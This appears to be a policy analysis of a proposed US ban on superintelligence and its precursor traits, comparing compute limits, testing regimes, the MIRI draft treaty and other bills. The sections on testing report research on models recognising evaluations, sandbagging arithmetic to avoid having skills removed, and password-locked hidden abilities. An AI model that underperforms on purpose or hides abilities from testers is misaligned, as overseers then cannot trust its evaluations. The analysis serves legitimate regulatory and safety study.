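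Developers have sometimes forecast skills successfully too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The report also gives an example of a skill that was hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

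Some apparent surprises come from how researchers score models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the task in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 98% per step, it finishes in about 67%. Researchers who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump that they could have anticipated by measuring each step.

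This helps a developer less than it might seem to, because long tasks also magnify forecasting errors. If the developer expected a 96% success rate per step and the model achieved 98%, that two-point error would mean a completion rate of 67% instead of 44% on a 20-step task. Most of the abilities that worry the sponsors involve long chains of steps.

Developers also have more control over a model's abilities than step 2 implies, especially in reinforcement learning. If Heron's developers train it on 5,000 exercises in breaking into practice networks, its skill at hacking is hardly accidental. But it might become about as skilled if they train it only on ordinary programming work.

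Developers can also base forecasts on trends across models. Fist and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled roughly every seven months. On that trend, a developer whose model can complete five-hour tasks should expect one that can complete 20-hour tasks about 14 months later. Fist and colleagues also cite a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

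Trends can also mislead. Fist and colleagues describe Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cybersecurity abilities of frontier models. They also think progress could slow if data runs short, or if gains on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, don't carry over to messier work. A trend is good evidence that some developer's model will probably have a given ability within a year or two, but much weaker evidence that a particular training run will produce it.

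Anthropic's securities filing of November 10 is the best example of a developer judging a worrying property in advance. The company concluded that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, partly because of what it expected from future models. A developer that has told investors this would find it hard to argue in court that its next model's abilities are unknowable.

Still, the filing only partly answers the objection. It concerned the overall rate of progress, which averages over many abilities and is easier to forecast than a single trait. It also gave little advance warning, since in August the company had still put its speedup below the threshold. And the company had reasons besides accuracy to say what it did. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as speculative and notes that Anthropic was about to go public and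 hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors would like to hear that AI is about to speed up a company's research. The company's lawyers would also rather disclose a risk too early than too late, because shareholders can sue over concealed risks.

If forecasts could be used to send people to prison, companies might stop making them, or at least stop writing them down. Congress could prevent that by requiring companies to make an honest forecast before each large training run and punishing those that don't.

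### Testing during the run

Step 3 is wrong if it means that nobody can test a model until training is over, because developers test snapshots during training. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run.

Such a schedule can leave long gaps. If Heron's makers first tested at 10^23 operations and tested again after every fourfold increase, the later tests would come at 4 × 10^23, 1.6 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The next would come at about 2.6 × 10^25, but Heron's training ends at 1.1 × 10^25. The last test would therefore take place when the run was 58% complete, before any of the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's policy also called for tests every three months, which would help, and a legislator could require more frequent tests during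 reinforcement learning.

Snapshots are also awkward to test. A model fresh from pretraining follows instructions poorly, so testers have to train it a little more before they can see what it can do. Even the finished model may improve without any change to its weights. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. Most of them raised scores on some test by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A company might test Heron honestly in April without finding the trait, and a customer with better tools might find it in June.

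Government testers would face the same difficulties with fewer people. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute therefore concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. S. 5493 would partly solve this problem by letting its department refuse approval, but an understaffed department would either delay every model or approve some it had barely examined.

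Models that recognize tests are a more serious difficulty. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 records of AI interactions came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably no worse at it.

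A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when it has a reason to do badly. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, gave models multiplication problems and a document that showed that scoring above 50% would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had this reason to do badly. A law that orders companies to remove dangerous abilities would put every capable model in a similar position. The experiment doesn't show that models hide their abilities in ordinary tests, because the researchers placed the incentive where the model would find it.

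Testers have a fairly good way to uncover a hidden ability, which is to train the model on the task instead of just asking it to try. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. But the method requires access to the weights and someone who can demonstrate the task well, which is a problem for tasks such as designing a nuclear weapon.

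### What a test result is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10% of large training runs yield a forbidden trait. A test catches 80% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of the models that don't. For 1,000 runs, the results are:

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the trait | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model lacks the trait | 45 | 855 | 900 |
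| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Before the test, each model had a 10% risk of having the trait. Of the 125 flagged models, 80 (64%) have it, as do 20 (about 2.3%) of the 875 cleared models, so the test gives a developer useful information. But if the law made companies delete every flagged model, they would destroy 45 lawful models along with 80 unlawful ones.

A second test of the same quality would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 64 of the 80 models with the trait and only about 2 of the 45 without it, so about 97% of the models that failed both tests would have the trait. In practice the mistakes probably are related, because a model that recognizes one test may recognize the next, and a harmless model that uses alarming language may fail both.

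If the catch rate fell from 80% to 40% because models recognized the test, 60 models with the trait would pass, and the share of cleared models with the trait would rise from 2.3% to 6.6%. The assumption that 10% of models have the trait matters even more. For hacking, which current models clearly can do to some extent, half of all frontier runs might be a better guess. With the original 80% catch rate, 94% of flagged models would then have the trait, but so would about 17% of cleared models, so passing the test would be a poor reason to trust a model.

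### How much a developer has to know

Step 4 is true if "tell" means "know for certain". But criminal law often requires less than certainty, and recklessness would be enough under S. 5493. In the example, a developer that keeps training after the test flags its model is accepting a 64% risk, which looks reckless on almost any view. If the test clears the model, the risk is 2.3%, and continuing to train would not look reckless on most views.

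It is hard to say whether starting a large run is reckless. Before the first test, every developer knows the risk is 10%. If that is enough to count as reckless, every large run is reckless from the start and the bill would deter all of them, as step 5 predicts. If it isn't, companies can start a run as long as they test properly along the way. The published accounts of the bill include no threshold, so prosecutors and judges would have to decide case by case unless Congress set one first.

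A 2024 federal policy on risky pathogen research addresses a similar problem. It covers experiments that are "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between people or evade immunity. An outcome meets that standard if scientists with the relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident of it. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the policy, but the standard remains a useful model for a law on AI training.

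An accident in Australia shows how the standard would work. In 2001, researchers who wanted to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox and some that had been vaccinated. The researchers had not meant to make a deadlier virus, so a rule that depended on their purpose would not have covered the experiment. A rule on reasonably anticipated results would have covered it only if experts at the time would have foreseen the danger. Some scientists said afterwards that experts should have foreseen it, because the protein was known to weaken the kind of immune response that clears such viruses.

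Applied to AI, this standard would defeat step 4. A developer would only need to know whether experts would give Heron 2 a non-trivial chance of being able to hack, not whether it will be able to. Experts would, since Heron can already find security holes. The standard would be easy to apply, but it would probably cover nearly every other large training run too, because experts would see a similar chance of hacking or of speeding up AI research.

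That is tolerable in biology because a scientist whose experiment falls under the policy has to explain the risks and benefits and wait for a review, and may then get permission. A scientist who breaks the policy risks losing federal funding. Under S. 5493, no review could make a forbidden trait lawful, and the penalty could be prison. A standard that is reasonable as a trigger for review would be very harsh as a definition of a crime. Biologists also agree more about pathogens than AI researchers do about superintelligence, so the panel of experts might give a useful answer on hacking but no clear answer on whether a training run could lead to superintelligence.

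### Whether the ban would come too late or deter everything

A penalty can change how companies train without stopping them, which is a third possibility besides the two bad outcomes in step 5. A trucking company doesn't know which journey will end in a crash, but because it has to pay for crashes, it maintains its brakes and limits its drivers' hours. Hernández relies on the same idea and wants strict liability for risky precursors, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness. Hernández cites European privacy law as a precedent, under which regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security whether or not the breach was deliberate.

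Deterrence depends largely on what a company can do to avoid the penalty. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic hoped for, faces dissolution whenever one of its training runs produces a forbidden trait. If that happens in the illustrative 10% of runs, each run carries an expected loss of $140 billion, and hardly any would be worth it. Now suppose the law spares companies that test each model, report any flag and delete the flagged model. The company then faces dissolution only for the 20 in 1,000 runs where the test misses a forbidden trait, and the expected loss per run falls to $28 billion. That is still very large, but a better test would reduce it, so the company would have a strong reason to pay for one. Both figures assume that the authorities eventually find every missed trait.

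Hernández's comparison with nuclear treaties has a weakness here. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and anyone who has plutonium can weigh it before using it. Hernández suggests equally firm thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous replication, but a developer can't measure a capability before training a model. It can only forecast the capability and then test for it. The nuclear example better supports limits on ingredients such as computing power, which Hernández calls a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around.

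Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about a disaster that would cost many times its value, and no one could collect damages after human extinction. A ban on precursors deals with this better than a lawsuit for harm, because a prosecutor can act before the disaster happens. Prosecution would come too late only if the first system with a listed trait were already beyond control. Current models have some of the traits and remain under their makers' control most of the time, which suggests there is usually time to act on precursors. There is much less reason to expect that time with superintelligence itself.

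Supporters might also reply that the bill is meant to deter large training runs. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told Cappelletti. For someone who thinks the next few models could be catastrophic, a rule that scares companies away from building them is doing what it should. This position is consistent, but people who hold it have to accept the drawbacks ITIF describes, including slower medical research and lost productivity. It also makes the list of traits partly unnecessary, because Congress could stop large runs more clearly by prohibiting them outright.

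### When the offense would occur

Suppose that on March 3, during reinforcement learning, Heron becomes able to break into well-defended networks, and nobody notices. A routine test flags the model on March 20, a slower test confirms the result on April 2, and the company deletes the weights on April 9.

The company has possessed a system with a forbidden trait since March 3. Whether it has committed a crime since then depends on what it knew. If it skipped a test that was due on March 1 because it feared the result, it was arguably reckless from the start. If it followed a sensible schedule, prosecutors would have trouble proving it was reckless before March 20.

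For the 13 days between the two tests, the company keeps the weights of a model that is probably unlawful, because it needs them for the second test. Unless the bill makes an exception for testing, the safest choice for its executives is to delete Heron on March 20. Under the illustrative figures, they would have a 36% chance of destroying a lawful model.

The summary that Sanders and Casar released in September includes the words "can easily be modified". If the bill still contains them, the offense could occur even earlier, before a model becomes superintelligent. A snapshot taken two days before that point would satisfy those words, because its makers would only have to continue the training run. Developers would find this version of the ban the hardest to obey, since no test of the snapshot as it stood would detect superintelligence.

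Customers could also discover a trait after release. If someone showed in June that Heron could hack when given better tools, the company would have possessed an unlawful system all along without having been reckless, but it would know about the trait from June on.

Congress could avoid much of this problem by criminalizing acts the developer controls, such as skipping a required test, hiding its result, or continuing to train or use a flagged model after a fixed number of days. Executives would then know at any time whether they were breaking the law.

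### Why self-improvement is different

The objection has little force against a ban on self-improvement if Congress writes the ban as a rule about what laboratories do. An ability can appear in a model's weights without anyone intending it, but Heron can't run its makers' research unless they give it access to their code and computers and let it start training runs. They know whether they have done that before the research begins, and their records would show it.

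Some advocates already speak of self-improvement as a practice. In September, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. His response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), called for immediate limits on "the use of" recursive self-improvement, which implies that it is something people choose to do. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations of AI research call for stronger safeguards, and a configuration is also something a laboratory sets up.

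S. 5493 takes the other approach, because its first precursor trait is the *capacity* to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A laboratory can observe whether AI is running its research, but it has to test for a capacity, and the tests may not match what happens in practice. Six of the researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) predicted that a system able to pass certain tests of research skill could automate a significant part of their work, and some descriptions of their jobs suggested it might take over half of their hours. But obstacles might prevent that, such as the computing power the agents would need or the researchers' need to know their own code in detail.

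A process rule could forbid a company from letting an AI system choose and launch training runs above a certain size without a person's approval for each one. Heron's makers would know before they launched Heron 2 whether they were complying. But the rule would leave Heron's abilities intact, so someone who stole the weights could use them to automate research elsewhere. The approvals would also have to be more than a formality.

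No one could write the same kind of rule for superintelligence, because producing it doesn't require any particular activity that a laboratory could agree to give up. Congress would instead have to restrict an ingredient such as training compute, as the bill's pause does, and that ingredient would be only loosely related to the result. Weapons design and hacking are intermediate cases. Heron's makers can leave virology papers out of the training data and break-in exercises out of the reinforcement learning, which would probably make Heron worse at both without removing either ability.

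## Rules that govern training instead of results

Training compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for a law to limit, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Other rules on AI development would stop data center construction, require testing or a license before release, or control how soon a new model may help build the next one.

### How a compute limit works

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND operations for N weights and D tokens, which put Heron's pretraining on 15 trillion tokens just under 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens it would have gone over:

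C = 6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25.

A model of Heron's size crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and one twice as large crosses it at half as many.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its makers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which agrees with the published estimates. A regulator who counted all the weights would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above a 10^25 limit.

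Under S. 5493, work on a system that crossed the threshold would stop during the pause. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission and test for serious risks, but may still train and sell it.

A limit of 10^25 operations would have affected a handful of companies in 2023, but it would now cover many models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above that level by June 2025, and the total must be considerably higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Cost is no longer much of a barrier, since DeepSeek put the final training run for V3 at about $5.6 million, and a run of 10^25 operations at the same price per operation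 would cost about $17 million.

### What a compute limit misses

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. A regulator could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but the rule would then reach smaller and smaller developers.

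Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer avoid most of the compute. If a startup trains a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens generated by Heron, the training takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of the limit. The EU's law also counts the compute used to produce synthetic data. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight in Heron, which adds 4 × 10^23 operations and brings the startup to only 5% of the limit. Counting Heron's own training as well would put the startup over the limit, but it would do the same to a student who trained a tiny model on a few of Heron's answers.

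The formula also works poorly for reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts that never become training data. If Heron makes a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 operations. If its makers then train it on only the best tenth, that step takes 6 × 10^23. A company that reported only the training step would leave out more than three quarters of the work. Even an accurate total counts all operations equally, although 10^24 operations of practice at breaking into networks would probably improve a model's hacking more than 10^24 operations of pretraining on web pages.

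A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing a model does afterwards. Models now solve harder problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and companies can run many copies at once. A data center that can perform 10^25 operations in 100 days could, at the same efficiency, run more than 100,000 copies of Heron, each writing 50 tokens a second. In practice the number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Still, a company barred from training Heron 2 could use tens of thousands of copies of Heron to look for better algorithms during the pause, then apply them when it ended.

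### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a proposed international agreement meant to close these gaps. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto decisions by its technical body. The agreement's three main parts would limit training, control AI chips and restrict research.

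The training limits are much lower than the one in S. 5493:

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, inspectors' approval and approved methods only |
| Over 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Over 10^23 on a model from before the agreement | Prohibited, with the same possible exemptions |

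For a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The technical body could examine snapshots of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Exemptions could cover self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

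Scher and colleagues set the prohibition slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. S. 5493 leaves open whether a developer may keep training an existing large model, which Scher and colleagues address with a separate limit for older models. Training Heron took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, 11 times the draft's limit, but its makers could keep using it. They could also ask inspectors to approve up to 10^23 more operations, about 1% of the original total, which is probably enough to fix a security flaw but too little to make Heron much more capable.

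The rules on chips are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward and could cap annual production.

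Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, and training a prohibited model on an undeclared cluster would take a long time. Chip factories are easier to monitor than clusters because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine needed to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain.

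Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about the restrictions on research, the most unusual part of the agreement, but they consider them necessary because better algorithms would otherwise undo the other limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually home computers would be enough to reach that ability. The agreement would therefore forbid research that makes general models more capable, while allowing work on safe, narrow applications. A sudden discovery would be harder to handle than steady progress, because it might come with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

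The draft would delay useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Chinese inspectors would see inside American training facilities, and could refuse to approve a medical model that needed more than 10^22 operations and had no exemption. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that governments would misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a few people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon, because anyone else would be accepting extensive surveillance to prevent something that might not happen.

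They want an international agreement because they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. By the first estimate, the unilateral pause in S. 5493 might gain the world only half a year.

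When Scher and colleagues published the draft, they believed it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. The case for that is weaker a year later. They warned that once a model could do much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough and governments would also have to control the use of existing models, which would be more invasive. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led 26% of its research and development in August. The research restrictions also depend on few people having the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. A government can interview that many researchers, but it would be much harder to find one person running a copy of an existing model to do forbidden research.

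### Stopping new data centers

Six months before S. 5493, Sanders proposed restricting AI data centers, which are easier to see than what S. 5493 would ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, would stop companies from building or upgrading these data centers, including those already under construction.

A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. An inspector could check the power supply and the cooling without knowing anything about AI. But the second test doesn't mention AI, so it would also stop construction of a large, liquid-cooled computer for weather forecasting.

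The bill would do little to stop training in data centers that already exist. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 chips. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's two-year figure, these would perform 10^25 operations in about eight days. The leading companies have sites many times larger. The moratorium would slow them down mainly when they needed more capacity or wanted to replace old chips with better ones, which would probably count as upgrading.

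The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and had expressly lifted it. The conditions include requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI, keeping data centers from raising electricity bills, and letting local communities reject them. The moratorium could therefore continue after every danger from superintelligence had gone away, because Congress had not agreed on union labor standards.

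S. 4214 would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. This partly answers ITIF's complaint that American restrictions would let China take the lead. But hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would immediately cut off American allies. It would also give China another reason to make its own chips.

### Testing and approval before release

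The bill that Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, relies on testing. According to the Senate's text of S. 2938, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's evaluation program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system.

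A developer can comply without its model passing any test. The program would test the system and give the developer a report on its risks, but the bill doesn't let the department block a model that does badly. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could use the model internally whatever the tests found. The bill is mainly a way for Congress to collect evidence, which is how its text describes the program's purpose. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The bill also mentions nationalization as one option for managing superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, welcomed this as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

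Heron used about a ninth of the compute that would bring it under S. 2938. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a company could train the equivalent of a 10^26 model with the compute Heron used. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Lawmakers may like to keep that power, but Congress would find it hard to update a technical threshold every year.

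The MONITOR Act would let the government refuse to allow the release of an advanced AI model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on December 3 as "commonsense regulations", in a release distributed by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before release. They add that this would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already treats new models. Because slow testing would delay releases, the companies would have a strong interest in a well-funded agency.

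Checks at release come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, or harm from a model's use inside the company. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy are drafting the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. These evaluators could see how a company uses a model before its release. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Jacobs described civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin around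 the middle of 2028. On Todd's extrapolation, Anthropic's research could be close to full automation before then.

The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an earlier version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", based on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with an emergency power for the government. That version, introduced by Representative Obernolte, a California Republican, would have overridden some state laws. Obernolte's office says Representative Scott Peters supported it partly because it would replace "a fifty-state patchwork". The revised version from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that neither it nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

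Reporting rules are harder to obey than they look because someone has to decide which incidents count. In 2022, Congress ordered companies to report serious cyberattacks, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, officials still hadn't settled which attacks companies must report four years later. The same could happen with AI. If an agent tries to open a forbidden website and a filter stops it, one company might file a report while another might record a successful test of its filter.

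### Limits on the pace of progress

Developers have already promised voluntarily to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow AI development. OpenAI joined Anthropic's pledge and paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month, leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump. Nobody can enforce such a promise if a company decides its rivals are getting ahead.

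Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. This rule would directly address the fear that AI will improve faster than people can test it. Unlike a compute limit, it would count progress from any source, including better algorithms. But it would need a reliable measure of capability. Given METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's speedup, a company capped at its earlier pace could be barely over the limit on one analysis and at nearly three times the limit on another. A developer could also stay under the limit by letting its models do badly on the tests, so the regulator would have to choose and run the tests itself.

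Amodei's proposal is easier to check. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would cost a company less than its length suggests, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose they work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *W* days, they do what would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay is

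*W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

A 90-day wait would delay research by about 21 days if the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, 45 days if it doubles the speed and 81 days if it multiplies the speed by ten. The rule would therefore be mild while AI adds little to research and much stricter if self-improvement accelerates sharply. It would also limit a company to at most about four rounds of improvement a year, however fast its models work, because each model would have to wait 90 days before helping to build the next.

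The phrase "much stronger" is the weak point. If a company compares each model only with the one before, it could build ten in a row, each 10% stronger than the last. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as strong as the original (1.1^10), and none would have had to wait. A law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a wait. Sixty days may also be too short to find a hidden problem. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice even the Hugging Face break-in.

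Foreign competition limits how often the government could impose the wait. If the American lead over China is still about six months and Chinese developers don't wait too, four delays of 45 days would use it up. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect established companies from new ones. The objection has some force against the required assessments and outside testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a startup. It is weaker against the wait, which mostly slows the company that is ahead, and that may well be Anthropic.

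### How other drafts define superintelligence

Process rules sometimes still need a definition of superintelligence. The MIRI draft limits training but also bans superintelligence outright, and S. 2938 defines it so that the Energy Department knows what to look for.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| S. 5493 | A system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
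| S. 2938 | A system that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control |
| MIRI draft | A system with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |

S. 5493 has the broadest definition, because a system needs to meet only one of its two tests. S. 2938 requires all three abilities, but it also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to have them. Heron equals or outperforms professionals on 64 of 100 tasks, so it meets the performance requirement in S. 2938. It would still fall outside the definition if it lost track of its work after a few hours. The MIRI definition is narrower still, because a system that did every job better than people would not qualify unless it could also destroy humanity.

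Scher and colleagues can use such a narrow definition because the agreement doesn't require anyone to prove that a system meets it. If a developer exceeded the training limits without authorization, the coalition would assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would need to establish only how much compute the developer had used and whether it had permission. A national ban, such as Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, could use the same approach. But this approach suits relations between governments better than criminal trials, where prosecutors normally have to prove what a defendant intended.

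### What each rule would catch and miss

Three hypothetical projects all use existing data centers. A weather service trains a forecasting model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A startup uses 1.2 × 10^23 operations to distill a small model from Heron, and the small model is very good at hacking. Heron's makers train Heron 2 with 2 × 10^26 operations and use it only internally, for AI research.

| Rule | Weather model | Small hacking model | Heron 2 |
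|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 limit | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| MIRI draft | Stopped, unless exempt | Needs inspectors' approval | Stopped |
| Data center moratorium | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Testing under S. 2938 | Not covered | Not covered | Tested, but internal use continues |
| Approval before release | Delayed, if the law covers it | Possibly missed | No check on internal use |
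| Wait before building the next model | No effect | No effect | Delayed |

Officials could apply most of these rules before or during training, while S. 5493's ban on traits depends on tests of a model that already exists. But they would sometimes misjudge which projects are dangerous. The 10^25 limit would block the harmless weather model and allow the hacking model. The MIRI draft has the best chance of catching both dangerous projects, but only because it requires approval for everything above 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the limit in S. 5493.

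Congress could reduce the harm from false alarms by treating a large training run as a reason to test the model instead of as an offense. The weather service would then lose a few weeks while evaluators confirmed that its model could forecast storms and do little else. This wouldn't catch the small hacking model, because nothing about its training would prompt a test. To catch it, the government would need a rule about what models can do, or would have to regulate Heron's makers, who sold the startup 2 trillion tokens of output.

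## How a breach would be detected, in the United States and abroad

Suppose S. 5493 is law and the pause has begun, but Heron's makers secretly train Heron 2 with 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the limit. They never release it and use it only for their own AI research. To bring a case, federal investigators would have to suspect a breach, gain access to the company and find records that prove it.

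### What outsiders can see

If each Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, the training run would need about 23,000 of them for 100 days. With cooling and networking, they would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 27,000 American homes. A new data center of that size is hard to hide because chip sellers know who bought the hardware, the power company knows who uses the electricity, and satellite images show the building and its cooling equipment.

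But Heron's makers probably wouldn't need a new building. If they already have a data center that draws 540 megawatts, Heron 2 would take up only 6% of its capacity. They could make room by postponing a few other jobs, and the site's total power use would hardly change.

Electricity bills would be more useful for clearing companies than for catching them. On H100s, 10^25 operations take about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours, so a company that used less than that during the pause can't have crossed the threshold with those chips. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, so investigators would also need to know which chips the company owned. A company that used a hundred times as much electricity might have broken the law, or it might have used the electricity to serve a lot of customers.

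Federal officials have little other information to start from. Fist and colleagues write that in January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over private industry, to collect information from frontier developers in confidence. That September it proposed a rule to make such reports regular, but never finalized it. Fist and colleagues want the Commerce Department's export-control office to track who buys US chips. With those records, investigators would at least know which companies to watch.

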